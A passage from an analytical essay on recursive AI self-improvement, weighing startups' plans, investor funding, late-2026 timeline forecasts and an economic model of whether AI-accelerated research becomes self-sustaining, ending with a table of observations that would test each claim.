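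Recursive's plan is closer to the research claim, although it can sound like the replacement claim. Socher does start from evolution, and in a talk written up by AI Engineer (2026) he described a "Eureka machine" that would eventually invent whatever humanity was going to invent. But in the interview *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, he said the main aim is to automate the whole process of having research ideas, implementing them and validating them, beginning with AI research. *Recursive Superintelligence*, a statement from GV, one of the lead investors, presents this work as a complement to pretraining. Huxiu reports that no startup, including Recursive, has yet got such a loop working.

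Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, has set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, and Schmidhuber, its chief scientific adviser, helps direct the research. Sakana contributed to DiscoPOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine. It reports in *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* that its ShinkaEvolve system found a new loss function that improves mixture-of-experts models. Sakana is therefore a bet on the component claim as well as the research claim. It stands out for its hope that self-improvement can work with modest compute. Schmidhuber told Der Spiegel (2026) that the only limits are "the speed of light and the available computing power", and Sakana most needs to get around the second. The company openly reports its failures so far, including self-modifications that passed benchmarks and then failed in deployment.

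Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, rejects pretraining altogether. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin explain that Sequoia Capital invested because Silver wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience, without imitating people. His 2025 essay with Sutton was milder, asking only that experience take over as human data ran out. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation, according to daily.dev's *DeepMind's David Silver just raised $1.1B*.

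If Ineffable succeeds, it will show that advanced AI doesn't need human text. It won't necessarily support the replacement claim, because people may design the learner, as they did for AlphaGo. Silver co-wrote the DiscoRL paper, so the superlearner could end up using a discovered rule. But the company's pitch is about where the learner gets its experience.

### Why the money is weak evidence

These are large sums for new companies but small ones for frontier developers. Recursive committed $410 million, about two-thirds of what it had raised, to a single multi-year computing contract with Amazon, according to Dina's *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* (2026). The company calls it the smallest deal of this kind it will sign. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than twice that amount in one year on training environments alone. Frontier developers seldom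 publish their total research budgets, but Recursive clearly can't afford many frontier-sized training runs, let alone a search that requires many of them.

An investor can also make money from ideas she expects to fail. If a company has a 5% chance of becoming worth 40 times what she paid and is otherwise worthless, she doubles her money on average. She can also back rivals that can't all be on the fastest path to advanced AI. Nvidia invested in both Recursive and Ineffable, as did Google, which invested in Recursive through GV. Index Ventures backed Ineffable and then co-led a $1 billion investment in Flapping Airplanes, which wants to train AI with less data and compute (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). Nvidia and AMD, another of Recursive's investors, make AI chips, so they gain when a startup spends its money on computing, whatever it discovers.

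Investors are partly paying for people. Jeff Dean, until recently Google's chief scientist, has raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, which aims to speed up science with AI and has hired 43 staff, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. That is about $28 million per employee.

The founders' commitment is somewhat better evidence, since they are spending years of their careers on this. In interviews by The Attack Surface, leading AI researchers often sincerely believed that recursively improving AI was a few years away, while skepticism was more common outside the leading companies. Insiders' views deserve some extra weight because they see unpublished results, but people who already believe in rapid self-improvement are also more likely to join those companies.

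### The forecasts of late 2026

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI quickly automates AI research. Its members have revised their forecasts several times since. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

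Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained one of their methods in August. They estimate how many times faster AI makes software engineers and assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current speedup at 2, the speedup at the automated-coder stage at 20, and the doubling time at 5 months. This gives

$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

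which leads from August 2026 to about May 2028. They also extrapolated AI companies' revenue and the length of task that AI can complete, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same answer.

By November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had revised their forecast again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. They changed the forecast mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, which they take to imply that AI makes progress there 1.7 times as fast. That speedup is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

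This is a reasonable way to update, but it places a lot of weight on one estimate whose evidence is mostly redacted.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, shortened his forecast at about the same time. On November 13, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said this would take most of a decade.

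His main reason is mathematics, where AI succeeds by persisting and by connecting ideas from neighboring fields. Critics reply that AI can't yet ask deep new questions. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, because a lab can use a training recipe that works without knowing why it works. He also thinks much of the field's progress comes from combining known ideas. His example is the transformer, which a researcher friend believes people could have invented two years earlier.

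The comparison is reasonable but limited. Lean's check of a proof is final, while a recipe's score on a small model is only weak evidence of how the recipe will do at full scale. The Anthropic agents' winning method, for example, failed on a production model.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, made the skeptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), published on September 27. It came out before Patel's essay, so it responds to the general argument rather than to that essay. Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His reasons are that real research is harder than benchmarks, ideas get harder to find, and keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies and points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated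 AI.

Almost all of this concerns the research claim. Lifland and colleagues' model tracks software engineers' speed, training compute and training efficiency. Patel's AI researchers would look for better training recipes. In these forecasts, a learning rule found by search would be one more efficiency gain, and someone could accept all of them while thinking the replacement claim has almost no chance of being true.

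Surveys don't forecast whether open-ended meta-learning will become a frontier route. A 2025 METR study asked about the speed of progress, specifically the chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 8%. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028, but his forecast doesn't specify how that successor would learn.

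None of these surveys and forecasts addresses whether a search over learners will produce general AI, so there is no expert consensus to report on the replacement claim. The closest question was in a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In that survey, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI, but the result doesn't show what they expected to work instead.

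### Does improvement feed itself?

Patel and Naam disagree mostly about one feedback loop, in which better models speed up research and faster research produces better models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reduce the question to three numbers. Progress accelerates by itself, with no growth in staff or chips, if

$$r \times e \times k > 1$$

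Here $r$ is the return to research, the percentage by which training efficiency rises for each 1% increase in research effort. If every discovery makes the next one harder, $r$ is small. $e$ is the proportional gain in research effort when models improve by one point on Epoch AI's capability index, and $k$ is how many points models gain as training becomes more efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues set $r$ at 1 because training efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate $k$ at 6.5 from how the index has risen with training compute. The loop sustains itself only if $e$ is at least $1/6.5$, which means a one-point improvement in models has to make research at least about 15% more productive.

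They estimate $e$ by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI was not clearly making engineers faster. In early 2026, Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is about 9% per point, compounded.

Suppose, then, that a lab's new model is one point better than its last. Research becomes about 9% more productive and training eventually becomes about 9% more efficient, which adds $0.087 \times 6.5 = 0.56$ of a point. That gain leads to another 0.32 of a point, then 0.18, and so on. These extra gains total about 1.3 points, on top of what more staff and chips would have achieved anyway, so the loop more than doubles the original gain before fading out.

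The result depends heavily on how much AI has really helped. The table repeats the calculation for other answers.

| Gain in research productivity over the 16 points | Gain per point | Points returned for each point gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (low end of a METR survey of technical workers) | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2 times (high end of that survey) | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4 times (Anthropic's engineers) | 9% | 0.56 |
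| 11.7 times (break-even) | 15% | 1.00 |

If Naam is right that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, each point returns 0.1 to 0.2. With the other numbers unchanged, AI would have made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. The average answer in Anthropic's Slack polls was 12 times, just past break-even. But the polls came after stronger models, which would spread the gain over more points, and they asked about people's own work, which is only one input to research.

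The value of $r$ matters just as much. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, as one 2026 estimate suggests, instead of threefold, $r$ would be about 2.1 and the break-even gain would fall to about 7% per point, which the Anthropic engineers' figure would exceed. However, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, $r$ is lower than 1.

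They conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but seems to be getting stronger. In a July 2026 note for METR with the same title, Whitfill and Cunningham say the least certain link is the one from better models to faster algorithmic progress ($e$ plus part of $r$). They say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". Estimates vary too widely to support a much stronger claim.

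Even if the loop passed break-even, it might not stay above it. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples. The robot quickly strips the branches it can reach, and then helps little until somebody builds a taller one. The speedrun fits this picture, since nearly every model found the same changes. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is more optimistic and argues that the feedback could outweigh these diminishing returns.

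Experiments may be the tighter limit. About 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and about 10% to final training runs. If a lab gets ten times as many ideas but no more chips, it can choose better which ideas to test, or it can end up with a long queue. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four labs to estimate which is more likely. They found that labor could replace compute fairly easily in one version of their analysis, but not in the version that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments. Tadepalli's dispute with METR over how much credit AI deserves at Anthropic also depends on how easily labor can replace compute.

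The time each cycle of improvement takes also limits how fast capabilities can grow. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that capabilities can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time per cycle shrinks toward zero. An improved training recipe has no effect until someone trains a model with it, which can take months. Lifland and colleagues added this delay to their model in August, which lowered the model's probability of very fast takeoffs.

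These limits also matter for the component claim. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only about 1.5-fold at small scale. If so, some of the most valuable improvements hardly show up on the small models that low-compute searches use.

### Observations that would test the claims

The table lists developments that should change someone's mind, and whether outsiders would see them.

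| Claim | Observation | Effect | Publicly visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A searched learner beats the best hand-designed one at equal total compute, and its lead grows with scale | Raises | Yes, if its makers publish |
| Replacement | A search still finds new, learnable tasks with ten times AdA's compute | Raises | Yes, if its makers publish |
| Replacement | The advantage of searched learners shrinks as networks grow | Lowers | Yes, in research papers |
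| Replacement | A hand-designed method lets frontier models keep learning after release | Lowers | Yes, in products |
| Component | A developer trains a frontier model with a discovered rule | Raises | Only if the developer reports it |
| Component | Labs buy fewer human-made environments because software invents them | Raises | Partly, through suppliers' sales |
| Component | Discovered rules win on small models but not on large ones | Lowers | Partly, since failures often go unpublished |
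| Component | Open models keep adopting hand-designed parts, such as Muon | Lowers | Yes |
| Research | Agents make a larger difference than extra chips in a controlled trial inside a lab | Raises | No, unless the lab shares it |
| Research | Agents in a public contest find a method like Muon, and large models adopt it | Raises | Yes |
| Research | Progress on capability indexes returns to its earlier pace although labs use agents more | Lowers | Yes |
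| Research | New generations of agents stall at about the same speedrun result | Lowers | Yes |

For the replacement claim, "equal total compute" has to include the compute used by the search, since a lab could instead use it for a larger hand-designed model. The component claim has an easier test, because a lab can divide the compute used to find a rule across every later run that uses the rule. A frontier lab could repeat DiscoRL's discovery run with small language models, then test the resulting rule on models of several sizes. The most informative result would be how the rule's advantage changes with model size.

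A hand-designed method that achieved continual learning would weaken the replacement claim, because continual learning is the most plausible contribution of a search over learners. If today's recipe produced general AI first, it would refute the claim, though people would argue for some time about whether this had happened.

A discovered learning rule will probably become public first in an open model, because developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot describe their optimizers and architectures in detail. Silence from the closed labs is harder to interpret. Google publicized a tiling rule that cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so it might also publicize a Gemini model trained with DiscoRL, but it might well keep that secret because a better learning rule is more valuable. Negative results usually stay private as well. Sakana has promised to publish its own, and a few careful large-scale experiments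 that failed would be more informative than another small success.

Outsiders can't run the most direct test of the research claim. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs randomly vary how much human or AI labor and experimental compute each team gets, then measure each team's progress. This would be expensive, and a much cheaper version is to ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, agents can't drive progress much faster than the supply of chips grows.

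Some forecasts have deadlines, such as Lifland and colleagues' prediction of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. By their definition, a lab with such an AI would rather lose the world's best human researchers than its AIs. If leading labs are still competing hard to hire those people at the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed down, the prediction was too early.
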